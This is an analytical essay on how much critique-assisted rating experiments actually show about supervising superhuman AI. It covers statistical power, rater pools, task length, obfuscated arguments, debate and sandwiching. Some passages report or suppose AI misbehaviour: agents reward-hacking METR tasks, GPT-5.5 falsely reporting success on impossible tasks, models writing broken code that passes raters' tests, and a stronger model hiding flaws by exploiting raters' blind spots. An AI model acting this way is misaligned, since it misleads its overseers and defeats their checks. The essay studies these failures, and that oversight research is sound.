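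Judd and colleagues show that when the number of items is fixed, adding people raises statistical power only up to a limit, which can be far below 100 per cent. They mention a research area in which the average study had 80 participants judge only 12 items. Brysbaert and Stevens add that having too few people also limits power, and that below a certain number of people, adding items cannot make up for the shortage.

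For a fixed amount of labour, it therefore helps to give raters different items. In an example from Judd and colleagues, 30 people each judge 15 items, and giving each person a separate set instead of a shared one raises the number of items in the study from 15 to 450. Saunders and colleagues did this well by having only one contractor judge each summary in each condition, which spread the work over many summaries.

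### When each rater works in both conditions

A study can use far fewer raters if each one judges some outputs with critiques and others without. A careful rater then raises the average in both conditions, and that effect cancels when researchers subtract one average from the other. The result still varies by chance because individual ratings are noisy and critiques help some raters more than others. Brysbaert and Stevens report that detecting a typical effect in psychology takes two separate groups of 99 people each, or 51 people in total if everyone works in both conditions.

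In the worked example, the same 40 people could each judge 25 of their 50 items with critiques and 25 without. If critiques help everyone equally, this lowers the smallest detectable effect from about 14 points to about 5.5. If the benefit varies between raters with a standard deviation of 10 points, the smallest detectable effect is about 7 points, and detecting a 5-point effect would take about 80 raters in total, compared with about 310 in the two-arm design.

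Judd and colleagues warn that the first condition can affect behaviour in the second, and that participants may guess what the study is about. In a critique experiment, a rater who has read 25 sets of critiques may have learned which flaws to look for. This would improve his later unassisted work, so the study would underestimate the effect of assistance. He might also have come to rely on the critic to find flaws, which would bias the result the other way. Randomising the order and comparing raters' first halves shows whether this has happened, but that comparison has the low power of a two-arm study.

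### What the 2022 error bars mean

Saunders and colleagues report that detection of planted flaws rose from 27 to 45 per cent with assistance, with error bars of 5 points on each rate. A note in the paper explains that the bars show one standard error, so they cover the true value only about 68 per cent of the time, though a reader could mistake them for 95 per cent intervals. If the two conditions are independent, the difference of 18 points has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1, and a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 32 points. The relative gain is even less precise, ranging from about 9 per cent more planted flaws found to about two and a half times as many. OpenAI announced the rise without any error bars.

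The same arithmetic applies to the paper's other results. The last three rows of the table come from the early trial, in which contractors saw zero, four or eight critiques.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques | Difference | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% | +18 points | +4 to +32 |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 | +0.34 | +0.12 to +0.56 |
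| Valid new critiques per summary | 0.18 | 0.24 | +0.06 | −0.09 to +0.21 |
| Flaws listed, four critiques shown | 0.74 | 1.06 | +0.32 | +0.15 to +0.49 |
| Flaws listed, eight critiques shown | 0.74 | 1.31 | +0.57 | +0.39 to +0.75 |
| Minutes taken, four critiques shown | 6.27 | 5.82 | −0.45 | −1.26 to +0.36 |

The evidence that critiques increased the number of flaws listed is strong. Contractors with critiques very probably also found more planted flaws, though the size of the gain is uncertain. The evidence in the third row, on new critiques, is weak. These critiques appear to be valid objections other than the planted flaw, so they are the closest the study comes to finding errors nobody knew about. Saunders and colleagues list the rise from 0.18 to 0.24 among their findings, but it is well within noise.

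An experiment with a standard error of 7.1 points has a minimum detectable effect of about 20 points, slightly more than the 18-point gain it found. If the true gain were 10 points, the experiment would reach significance only 29 per cent of the time, and the significant results would average about 18 points. This is not evidence that the true gain is 10 points, and 18 remains the best single estimate. But a replication that found a gain of 8 or 10 points would not contradict the original.

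These intervals could be slightly too wide, because contractors judged the same summaries in both conditions and a paired analysis would take advantage of that. They could also be too narrow, because neither method Saunders and colleagues used to calculate error bars accounts for how other contractors might have behaved. Some error bars come from bootstrapping, which estimates how much a result would vary with other passages by repeatedly drawing passages at random from the data, with repeats, and recalculating the result. The rest are ordinary standard errors of the mean.

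How much this matters depends on the number of contractors in the assistance experiment, which the paper does not report. The design needed at least six for each question, and the acknowledgements list 19 of the people who supplied data for training the models. The error bars on the planted flaws correspond to about 90 independent judgements per condition. If 19 contractors shared these equally and ρ was 0.1, the interval for the gain would widen to between 2 and 34 points. With six contractors, it would run from −3 to 39, and the gain would no longer be statistically significant. Given the design, many contractors probably worked in both conditions, which would remove some of this extra uncertainty.

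The researchers released the experiment's data, which they describe as containing the critiques shown and written, the ratings and the intended flaws. If the file also identifies which contractor made each judgement, anyone could count the contractors, estimate ρ and calculate proper intervals.

In the code experiment, McAleese and colleagues reported that contractors preferred an assisted person's review 60.4 per cent of the time, with a 69 per cent interval of 58.0 to 62.8, again about one standard error on either side. The 95 per cent interval is roughly 56 to 65. If each contractor made 20 comparisons with ρ at 0.1, and the published interval ignored this correlation, the 95 per cent interval would widen to about 53 to 68. That is still above 50 per cent, so the number of contractors is a smaller concern than what their preference measures.

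Low power also makes negative results hard to interpret. In their side experiment on competition problems, McAleese and colleagues found that critiques had a small positive effect that was not statistically significant. This result is consistent with either no benefit or a modest one. In the exam experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues, the smallest detectable effect would be about 24 points even if each condition had 64 fully independent answers, so changes between −3 and +8 points are weak evidence in either direction.

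### The abandoned comparison experiment

Before settling on counting flaws, Saunders and colleagues tried to measure something closer to what RLHF needs. They asked contractors to compare answers with or without critiques, hoping to show that critiques made a single person's choices more accurate. Summaries have no answer key, so they used the judgments of panels of five unassisted people as ground truth.

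Contractors who saw critiques written by people agreed with the panels significantly more often. Critiques written by the model brought small improvements, but these were within the noise. Assistance made comparisons faster, but not finding flaws. The researchers dropped the experiment because observing any effect took much more effort and labelling.

A panel is a reasonable standard if people make mistakes independently. In the paper, contractors agreed on about 75 per cent of comparisons between answers. If one answer in each pair is really better and errors are independent, this implies that each person is right about 85 per cent of the time, and that a majority vote of five people would be right about 97 per cent of the time.

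Agreement with the panel can be misleading when people share a blind spot. Suppose everyone without help prefers the worse answer in 10 of 100 pairs because its flaw is hard to see. An assisted rater who judges all 100 pairs correctly agrees with the panel on 90, while an unassisted rater who misses only those 10 flaws agrees on all 100. The assisted rater scores lower because of the cases in which critiques helped, so the experiment could have underestimated their value.

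The significant gain from human-written critiques shows that the method could detect some kinds of help. The gain from the model's critiques was not significant, but this does not establish that they helped less than the human ones, and the paper gives no figures for either gain. Contractors in a separate test did rate the model's critiques as less helpful, but those critiques may still have helped by an amount too small for the experiment to detect.

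A clear answer would have required a lot of human labour. If unassisted accuracy is 85 per cent, detecting a gain of 5 points takes about 800 pairs of answers. Each pair needs seven judgements (five from panel members, one from an assisted rater and one from an unassisted rater), for a total of 5,600. At five minutes each, they would take about 470 hours. Correlation within raters would increase this figure, while using the same pairs in both conditions would reduce it. OpenAI could have afforded the work, but it would have produced only one result about one critic, on summaries that contractors could already judge fairly well.

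### A larger sample of the same pool

More contractors from the same source would narrow the intervals, but the error in using one group's result to predict another's has two parts:

total error = sampling error + (true effect in the pool − true effect among the intended raters)

A larger sample reduces sampling error, but not the error from recruiting only one kind of rater. If critiques raise contractors' detection rate by 15 points and specialists' by 5, a study of 10,000 contractors will produce a precise estimate of 15, which is still wrong for specialists. The 2025 and 2026 studies that recruited hundreds of raters have the same limitation, to the extent that each drew on one kind of person.

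McAleese and colleagues describe their contractors as a representative sample of the experienced people who labelled data for ChatGPT, and add that some other people could surely outperform the models. This was the right pool for a developer deciding whether to give critiques to its present workforce. It is a less obvious choice for learning about the supervision of superhuman systems, where a developer would presumably want the best judges it could find. The contractors sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries. Specialists would find more bugs unaided, leaving less for critiques to add, but they would also be better at recognising which critiques are true. The contractors' results don't show which of these effects matters more.

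Judd and colleagues observe that using a more uniform group of people or set of items increases statistical power but restricts the conclusion to similar people and items. Saunders and colleagues' contractors were fluent English speakers, mostly native, who worked for hourly pay and received instructions and feedback from the researchers. This uniformity, like the choice of longer passages, makes a real effect easier to detect, but the effect may be smaller among less closely managed raters or on shorter texts.

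The summary experiment was also unusually self-contained, with OpenAI's contractors doing all the rating work, from writing the questions to judging which critiques were valid. The same pool had supplied the critic's training examples, and Saunders and colleagues describe the arrangement as using models to make their labelers more careful. If these contractors tended to overlook a certain kind of error, the critic would have had few examples of it to learn from, and the contractors would rarely have planted it or credited anyone with finding it. Such an error could be common in the summaries without showing up in the results, however many contractors from that pool took part.

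The overlap may also have inflated the assistance effect. A contractor can quickly recognise a complaint like those he and his colleagues write every day, because he knows the wording and shares the same idea of what counts as a flaw. Raters from another pool might find the same critiques harder to check or less relevant. Testing this would require a second group of raters who had no part in training the critic. Even a fairly small group would provide information that thousands more judgements from the original contractors could not.

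## Short tasks, easy checks and flaws that can be pointed to

Most outputs in OpenAI's experiments were short and fairly easy to check, and using new raters would not change that. Critiques need testing on harder tasks, which can be difficult to judge for several unrelated reasons. The output may take a long time to review, a flaw may be hard to confirm even after someone has stated it, or a flaw may not be in any one place, so the critic has nothing specific to point to.

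Checking a telephone directory for one wrong number would take weeks, but anyone told which number is wrong can confirm it with a single call. A one-line claim that an encryption library is insecure takes seconds to read, but few people can tell whether it is true. A hospital rota can be impossible to staff even if someone is available for each shift taken separately.

| | Time involved | Confirming a stated flaw | Where the flaw sits |
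|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (2022) | About 6 minutes to review | Usually means finding a sentence in the passage | In one statement, or in an omission |
| Code (2024) | About 50 minutes to review | Often possible by running the code, harder with unfamiliar libraries | Mostly in a few lines of one short program |
| Agents' work (late 2026) | Often hours of human work to produce | Easy for a program that crashes, hard for a doubtful research conclusion | Anywhere from one line to the whole project |

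### Task lengths then and now

The code reviews took about eight times as long as the summary reviews, but the programs were short. McAleese and colleagues kept only the largest block of code from each ChatGPT response, so reviewers didn't have to work with several files or navigate a larger project. They acknowledged that this setup resembled the ChatGPT of 2024 and not the agents they expected in future.

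METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can do. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the human time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 put this horizon at about 12 hours for the best public models, with a range of 5 to 61 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Twelve hours is 120 times as long as a summary review and about 14 times as long as a code review.

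Estimates from later in the year vary widely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents completed OpenAI's own research tasks unaided in October. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

| Current work | Human time | Compared with a 6-minute review | Compared with a 50-minute review |
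|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research tasks, 46% success | 2–4 hours | 20–40 times | 2–5 times |
| OpenAI research tasks, 35% success | 4–8 hours | 40–80 times | 5–10 times |
| METR's 50% horizon, spring 2026 | About 12 hours | 120 times | 14 times |
| Todd's estimate, late 2026 | 30–40 hours | 300–400 times | 36–48 times |

These ratios compare the time people need to do a task with the time raters needed to review one. If reviewing takes a tenth as long as doing, a 12-hour task needs 72 minutes of review, which is not much more than raters spent in 2024. If reviewing takes as long as doing, the ratio of 14 still applies. Raters in the code study spent 50 minutes on programs that were typically quite short, which is some reason to expect slow reviews.

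A task that is 14 times as long also need not be 14 times as hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. He found that difficulty for the models barely changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes and then rises steadily, so the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much bigger than the step from 3 minutes to 30. If the difficulty of reviewing follows a similar curve, which is only a guess, the move from summaries to code was a smaller advance than the times suggest, and most of the increase in difficulty is still to come.

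Naam thinks that figures like METR's greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and reports that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

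By Naam's figures, the tasks that agents do reliably take no longer than those in the critique experiments. But developers need raters most where agents are unreliable. At the 50 per cent horizon, agents fail half their tasks by definition, and some of the failures will look like successes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that assignments that appear complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct.

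Automatic tests miss some of these failures too. Metavert reports that in METR's tasks of over eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. The usual reason is reward hacking, in which an agent passes the test without doing the task as intended. Language models, keyword searches and METR staff flag suspicious runs, which several people then check. This is already a kind of critique assistance on long outputs, but it has no unassisted group for comparison. There are also few long tasks to study. By January, METR had more than doubled its supply of tasks of eight hours or longer, but still had only 31 (METR, 2026).

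Length matters much less if raters can divide the work. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. Similarly, if a developer split the review of a thousand separate answers among raters, each helped by a critic, the existing experiments would be a fair guide to the result. But raters who each see only a tenth of a debugging session may all approve their part and miss why the system still fails.

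### Headroom and easy confirmation

Saunders and colleagues list the ease of their task as a limitation. People could already judge the summaries fairly well, which left little headroom, or room for improvement, and they warned that the gains might not reappear on harder tasks. Whether an easy task makes critiques look better or worse than they are depends on what makes it easy. Assuming that critiques never cause a rater to miss a flaw he would otherwise have found,

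E = (1 − D₀) × c × a

where E is the assistance effect and D₀ the detection rate without critiques, as before. The headroom is 1 − D₀. Among the flaws that raters would miss alone, c is the share the critic names, and a is the share of those that the rater then accepts.

A critic's benefit is hard to detect when raters already find most flaws alone. If raters find 90 per cent of flaws alone and a critic points out 80 per cent of the rest, the critic adds only 8 percentage points even when raters accept every criticism. Most small studies would miss an effect of that size. On a task where raters find 20 per cent of flaws alone, the same critic would add 64 points if raters again accepted every criticism.

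Easy confirmation, by contrast, makes the effect larger. Suppose raters find 40 per cent of flaws alone, the critic names 60 per cent of the rest, and raters accept 95 per cent of these because they can look them up. The critic then raises the share of flaws found by 34 percentage points. On a harder task, raters might find only 10 per cent alone and accept only 20 per cent of the true critiques, because they can't tell which critiques are true. Raters now miss more flaws, and the critic still names 60 per cent of those, but the effect falls to 11 points.

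A rater who believes everything the critic writes will accept every true critique, but also every false one. If a is the chance that a rater accepts a true critique and b is the chance that he accepts a false one, his acceptance multiplies the odds that the critique is true by a/b. If he accepts 95 per cent of true critiques and 5 per cent of false ones, his acceptance multiplies the odds by 19. If he accepts 60 per cent of each, the odds stay the same, so his acceptance is no evidence that the critique is true.

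The planted flaws from 2022 don't fit well with the idea that raters had little room to improve, because unassisted raters missed 73 per cent of them. The gain of 18 points implies that c × a was about 25 per cent. The raters probably could have found these flaws but didn't look closely enough at the long passages. Someone told that the soldiers came for Yafa's father, not her mother, can check this by finding one sentence. The experiment therefore shows critiques making up for limited attention, whereas the concern with superhuman systems is that raters will lack the ability to judge.

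Critiques were harder to confirm in the code study, where raters sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge. McAleese and colleagues planted bugs partly because contractors had difficulty checking obscure claims. The scoring largely avoided this problem, because contractors who compared critiques saw a description of the known bug and could check whether a critique matched it. This is the right way to score a critic, but it doesn't measure how often a rater without the description would have recognised the critique as true.

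For some questions, checking a critique may be no easier than judging the original answer. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change. Judging an answer may raise complex economic questions, which may require predicting the effects of climate change. A critic can point out a doubtful prediction in one sentence and still leave the rater with as much work as before.

### Flaws that sit in no single place

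CriticGPT's format depends on flaws having a location. Each comment begins by quoting part of the answer and then explains what is wrong with it, and the search method described earlier forces the model to choose a passage before it comments. The planted bugs suited this format because contractors made them by editing particular places in the code. McAleese and colleagues say that complex bugs in real software can be spread over many lines and may be hard to locate or explain, and that they did not investigate such bugs.

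Most of the model-written critiques in the summary study were about omissions, which have no location in the summary. These flaws were still easy to state and confirm, because the critic could say what was missing and the rater could find it in the passage. An agent's research report might similarly omit a comparison that would have overturned its conclusion. The rater then has no source text to check, and someone may need to run the experiment.

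Outputs whose parts are all acceptable on their own are harder still. Consider four statements about two switches: at least one is on; the first is on or the second is off; the first is off or the second is on; at least one is off. Any three of these can be true together, but all four cannot, so no single statement is the wrong one. A rater can check this by trying the four possible settings. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and a critic who only says that the statements conflict gives the rater little help.

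Saunders and colleagues included a puzzle of this family, called 3-SAT, among several artificial tasks for testing critics without human raters. The model had to assign true or false to each variable so that every condition held, and a critique had to name a condition that failed. Checking such a critique means looking at three variables. The researchers chose these tasks partly because critiques of them were easier to evaluate than the answers. This was reasonable because a program could then score everything, but it meant selecting tasks for the same property that the case for critiques depends on.

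A critic may also be able to tell that an answer is poor without being able to point to a specific flaw. For summaries, the researchers found that their model was more accurate at picking the better of two answers when it gave a yes-or-no judgement of whether each had a flaw than when it wrote critiques for a person to assess. They suggest the model might recognise a contractor's writing style and guess that this contractor tends to make mistakes. Such a guess may be useful evidence about quality, but it doesn't give a rater anything to check in the summary itself.

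### Locating errors in long reasoning

A rater can correctly reject a flawed answer without identifying what is wrong with it. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) observe that most studies of scalable oversight check whether judges reach the right verdict, but seldom whether they found the real error. They also describe the tasks in earlier critique research, including summaries, as relatively simple. Their dataset has five collections of questions and worked solutions. Four cover medicine, mathematics, science and programming, and the fifth mixes law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Experts marked the solutions as correct or flawed, and for most of the flawed ones they recorded where the error was or described it.

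This allows two scores, one for the verdict and one for identifying the error. The second is much harder to get right by luck. If half the solutions are flawed, a judge who tosses a coin gets half the verdicts right, but a judge who picks a sentence at random from an 11-sentence solution with one flawed sentence finds the flaw 9 per cent of the time. One part of the programming collection consists entirely of arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify its errors. A rater who accepted such an argument as a critique would get the verdict right but believe something false about the program.

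Recchia and colleagues used the collections to test language models and did not compare raters with and without critiques. Their material also does not include the hardest cases. In the mathematics and science sets, the judge has to find the first error, which assumes there is one. In the mixed set, experts labelled each sentence separately, and the researchers left out sentences on which no majority agreed. Solutions in that set average 10 to 13 sentences. These choices make sense for building a reliable test, but they favour errors that have a definite location and that experts recognise.

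### Obfuscated arguments

In the extreme case, an argument is wrong but nobody can show which step is wrong. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues called this the obfuscated arguments problem in a 2020 post, *Debate update*. They were studying debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In their experiments, people played the debaters, and dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The group had no fix and thought the problem might limit debate and related methods.

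If an argument has 100 steps and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being false, the chance that every step is true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the argument is probably unsound. Yet a rater who examines any single step will rightly judge it 99 per cent likely to be true. If exactly one step is false and the critic doesn't know which, eight critiques of different steps have an 8 per cent chance of including it.

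The critic can still object that long arguments of this kind are unreliable, but that applies equally to a sound argument of the same length. A rater who rejected both would lose the benefit of a capable author model. The author model may also be unable to find the error, rather than hiding it, in which case a critic of the same ability probably can't find it either.

A critique experiment with planted flaws cannot test for this problem, because whoever plants a flaw knows where it is. Natural flaws that an earlier rater caught have the same limitation. Critiques could therefore do well on both kinds of flaw and still be useless against obfuscated arguments.

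Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in 2025 with prover–estimator debate. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, assigns each a probability and does not have to say which one is false. The prover then challenges an estimate it considers wrong, and the process repeats on that smaller claim. The three researchers proved that an honest debater can win without needing far more computing power than its opponent, provided the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion much. The 100-step argument isn't stable. Cutting the chance of error at each step from 1 to 0.1 per cent raises the chance that the whole argument is sound from 37 to 90 per cent, and few raters could tell those two error rates apart.

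The proof is an advance because it shows that obfuscation need not defeat every form of assistance. But it concerns idealised debaters and a different procedure from giving a rater a list of critiques. The problem remains open for critique assistance as OpenAI tested it.

### Research without a crisp standard

An overall assessment can also be wrong when every piece of evidence behind it is right. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for AI agents that research whether the next generation of AI is safe. Someone has to combine many results into an overall assessment, and the results share assumptions, methods and often the model that produced them. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, and it passes five tests, each of which a safe system is three times as likely to pass as an unsafe one.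 If the tests are independent, the odds of safety are 3⁵ to 1, and the chance that the system is unsafe is 0.4 per cent. If all five depend on the same assumption and would always give the same result, they count as one test, and the chance is 25 per cent. A critic could examine the report on each test and correctly find no flaws.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which do not. Fuzzy tasks are not always hard to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define one. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement on them is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a future system. The paper argues that existing methods, including recursive reward modelling and debate, may fail on these tasks because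 they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Irving is an author of both this paper and the 2025 proof.

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in agents' research are still easy to catch. Given impossible coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples, and a critic could expose such a report by running the code. Critiques might be especially useful against mistakes that no human colleague would make. Bowkis and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). A reviewer might never think to check the file name, but would see the problem once someone pointed it out.

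Tests of current models on fuzzier work are less encouraging. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest evaluations of models on work relevant to AI research. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People are still the better judges of such work, so they do not yet need a critic's help to supervise it. But a model that scores arguments poorly is also likely to critique them poorly, and the gains on summaries and code give little reason to expect that its critiques would help.

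## Gaps in the task and gaps between the systems

A rater may be unable to judge a research report because he has an hour and a proper check would take a week, or because the model that wrote it understands the subject much better than he does. Supervising superhuman AI involves both problems, and assistance that helps with one may not help with the other.

### Two gaps that can occur separately

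A task gap exists when the rater cannot reliably judge a particular output unaided because he lacks time, knowledge or access to a text. Its size is A* − A₀, where A₀ is the rater's accuracy on his own and A* is the accuracy of an expert who has the text and enough time. A system gap exists when the author model is more capable than the rater in general, including at getting the rater to believe what it chooses. Researchers can often close a task gap by giving the rater the text or more time, but neither would close a system gap.

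Each gap can occur without the other. Someone judging a weak model's summary of a story he has not read faces a task gap, even though he could write a better summary than the model if he had the story. An accountant checking a short sum by a very strong model faces a system gap but no task gap, because he can redo the sum in a minute. A task gap therefore shows up as a low D₀, the detection rate without critiques, but D₀ may not reveal a system gap, which is a relation between the rater and the author model.

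Formal work sometimes merges the two kinds of gap. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assigns a capability κ to the judge and to each of two AI advisers, and assumes that unaided accuracy increases with κ. The setting counts as scalable oversight if the judge's κ is lower than the better adviser's. This is convenient for proofs, but it treats a person who has read the passage as more capable than one who hasn't, so an experiment can meet the definition just by hiding a text from the judge.

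### How researchers create task gaps

Two common methods are to hide the text and to limit reading time. QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions, uses stories of about 5,000 words that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, so a five-minute limit forces people to rely on help. Researchers can also hire people without the relevant training and ask them about surgery, contract law or the grammar of Lojban, as Recchia and colleagues did in their 2025 experiments.

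Gaps made in these ways can be easy to close. In the first of those experiments, people working from their own knowledge got 55 per cent of two-choice questions right. In the second, on similar subjects, ten people with no AI help and about 20 minutes of web searching per question got 73 per cent right. People who also saw a model's answer did about equally well. Ten people is a very small sample, and the questions differed between the experiments, but much of the original gap may have come from the lack of a search engine.

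### Cotra's sandwiching proposal

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed a way of learning from task gaps. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than one group of people but worse than another. The less capable group tries to get the model to perform as well as the experts would want, using whatever tools they like. The experts only check the result at the end.

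Her main example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It had learned from a lot of text about illness, but it was as likely to imitate a random internet user as to give its best advice. In a sandwiching experiment, people with no medical training would have to get good advice out of it without asking a doctor. They would be in a similar position to anyone supervising a superhuman system, except that doctors could judge afterwards whether they had succeeded.

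One commenter on Cotra's post said the problem is centuries old, since a business owner who doesn't know the law has to get a good contract from a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. The commenter still expected an owner who is also a legal expert to get a much better contract. If people have never found a reliable way to supervise someone somewhat better informed, a successful sandwiching experiment would be a real advance, even with no gap between the systems.

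### The first test, with ten participants

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The model had 52 billion parameters and was not specially trained as a critic. One task used exam questions from a collection called MMLU, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY with a five-minute limit. All questions had four possible answers.

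The researchers hired ten people, five for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. The interface showed the correct answer after each question, feedback that nobody supervising a superhuman system would have.

In each group, one person working alone beat the model's best score, with 84 per cent on the exam questions and 89 per cent on the stories. The researchers excluded these two people because sandwiching requires non-experts who do worse than the model, so the results come from four people per task. Including them would have raised the average unassisted accuracy in the table from 57 to about 63 per cent on the exam questions, and from 49 to about 57 per cent on the stories.

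| Who answered | Exam questions | Stories, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model were more accurate than either the model or people working alone. The help closed (A₁ − A₀) / (A* − A₀) of the task gap, where A₁ is accuracy with help. This is about 55 per cent for the exam questions and 63 per cent for the stories. The exam percentage is rough because its expert figure is a guess at how well a committee of specialists would do.

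What the participants did to close the gap matters more for supervision than how much of it they closed. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggested a simple strategy that could explain part of the exam result, in which people answer when they know and otherwise accept the model's answer. A rough calculation shows that it could explain all of it. Suppose a person knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. An unassisted score of 57.2 per cent then implies

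k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572, so k ≈ 0.43

If the person takes the model's answer whenever he doesn't know, and the model is right on 57.2 per cent of those questions, he will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76 per cent, without having to evaluate anything the model says. The actual score was 75.4 per cent.

The same calculation for the stories gives 72 per cent, almost five percentage points below the actual 76.8. Participants in the story task asked the model for quotations and searched the story for them, which is a real way to check an answer. Recchia and colleagues also found that on the exam questions, longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. That is weaker evidence for their explanation than it seems, because people probably talk longer about questions they find hard.

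Under this strategy, the person adds k(1 − m) to the accuracy of a model that answers a share m of questions correctly. The gain is about 18 points for the 2022 model but only 2 points for a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, and even less if the model already correctly answers every question the person knows. Recchia and colleagues chose questions that people would know little about. People who talked to a model that was right 75 per cent of the time reached 71 per cent accuracy, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

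### Debates with different kinds of gap

Several debate experiments used the same QuALITY stories, so their results can be compared across kinds of task gap. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people who had limited time with the story. Michael and colleagues (2023) let only the debaters read the story, and debate beat consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the story from the judges, and their human judges benefited substantially from debate.

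A likely reason is that debaters who alone can see the text can give the judge information the judge lacks. Debaters in experiments of this kind could also show the judge verified quotations, so a judge who trusted neither side could still rely on the quoted text. A person who has the story and five minutes may do better to search it than to read arguments about it. The debates also differed in length, so the kind of gap may not fully explain the results.

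Hiding a text from the judge is a poor model of a gap between the systems, because a superhuman system's advantage would not consist of a document that it could quote verified passages from. In experiments with AI judges, the benefit of debate mostly disappeared when the debaters had no hidden text.

Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no such text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a strong Anthropic model from late 2025, debated scientific and technical facts, such as whether a European fusion reactor had set an energy record, in front of people recruited online. These people's accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. With consultancy, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

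The improvement is statistically significant, but the final score is low for questions with two possible answers. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 47 to 68, so judges who had read a debate may have done no better than guessing. Their final score was also only 9 points above the consultancy group's, a difference that chance could easily produce with groups of this size. Other participants read debates before joining group discussions, and their accuracy rose too, from 52 to 63 per cent in one condition and from 50 to 54 in another. Together, the results suggest that debate helped a little.

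This study has more of a system gap than the earlier ones, because the debaters knew more than the judges across many subjects. But the task gap was still ordinary, since a few minutes with a search engine would have settled most of the questions. Carro and colleagues did not directly vary the gap between judge and debater. Judges who were less confident beforehand gained about 4 points more than the others, which might mean debate helps more when the gap is larger, but the difference was not significant. Rahman and colleagues (2025) compared judges with different beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change, which varies bias rather than ability. None of these studies shows what happens to the same people on the same questions when only the system gap grows.

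### What a system gap adds

A more capable author model may use concepts that the rater lacks. Cotra's example of a system that is superhuman in a strong sense is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. It plays better moves than the top professionals, who probably could not reliably recognise some of these moves as good. A critic can help a hurried rater by pointing out which sentence to check, but no comment that brief will help a rater who would need years of study to see why a move is bad.

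The model may also be able to predict how raters go wrong. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2020) set out to predict the moves of chess players at many skill levels, and when a player would make a serious mistake. They wanted to make chess programs better partners and teachers, but a program that can predict which positions confuse a player of a given strength could also steer the player into them.

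An author model with this knowledge affects which flaws are left for raters to find. Suppose its outputs contain 50 obvious flaws and 50 obscure ones, and raters catch 80 per cent of the obvious flaws and 10 per cent of the obscure ones. They find 45 of the 100. If the model learns to correct 40 of the obvious flaws, raters find 13 of the remaining 60, or 22 per cent. If it learns to replace those 40 with obscure ones, raters find 17 of 100. The two detection rates are similar, but raters miss 47 flaws in the first case and 83 in the second.

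Training can produce this effect without a system gap. Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed that small models learned to write broken programs that passed raters' simple tests. With a system gap, a model could hide flaws from raters who check more carefully.

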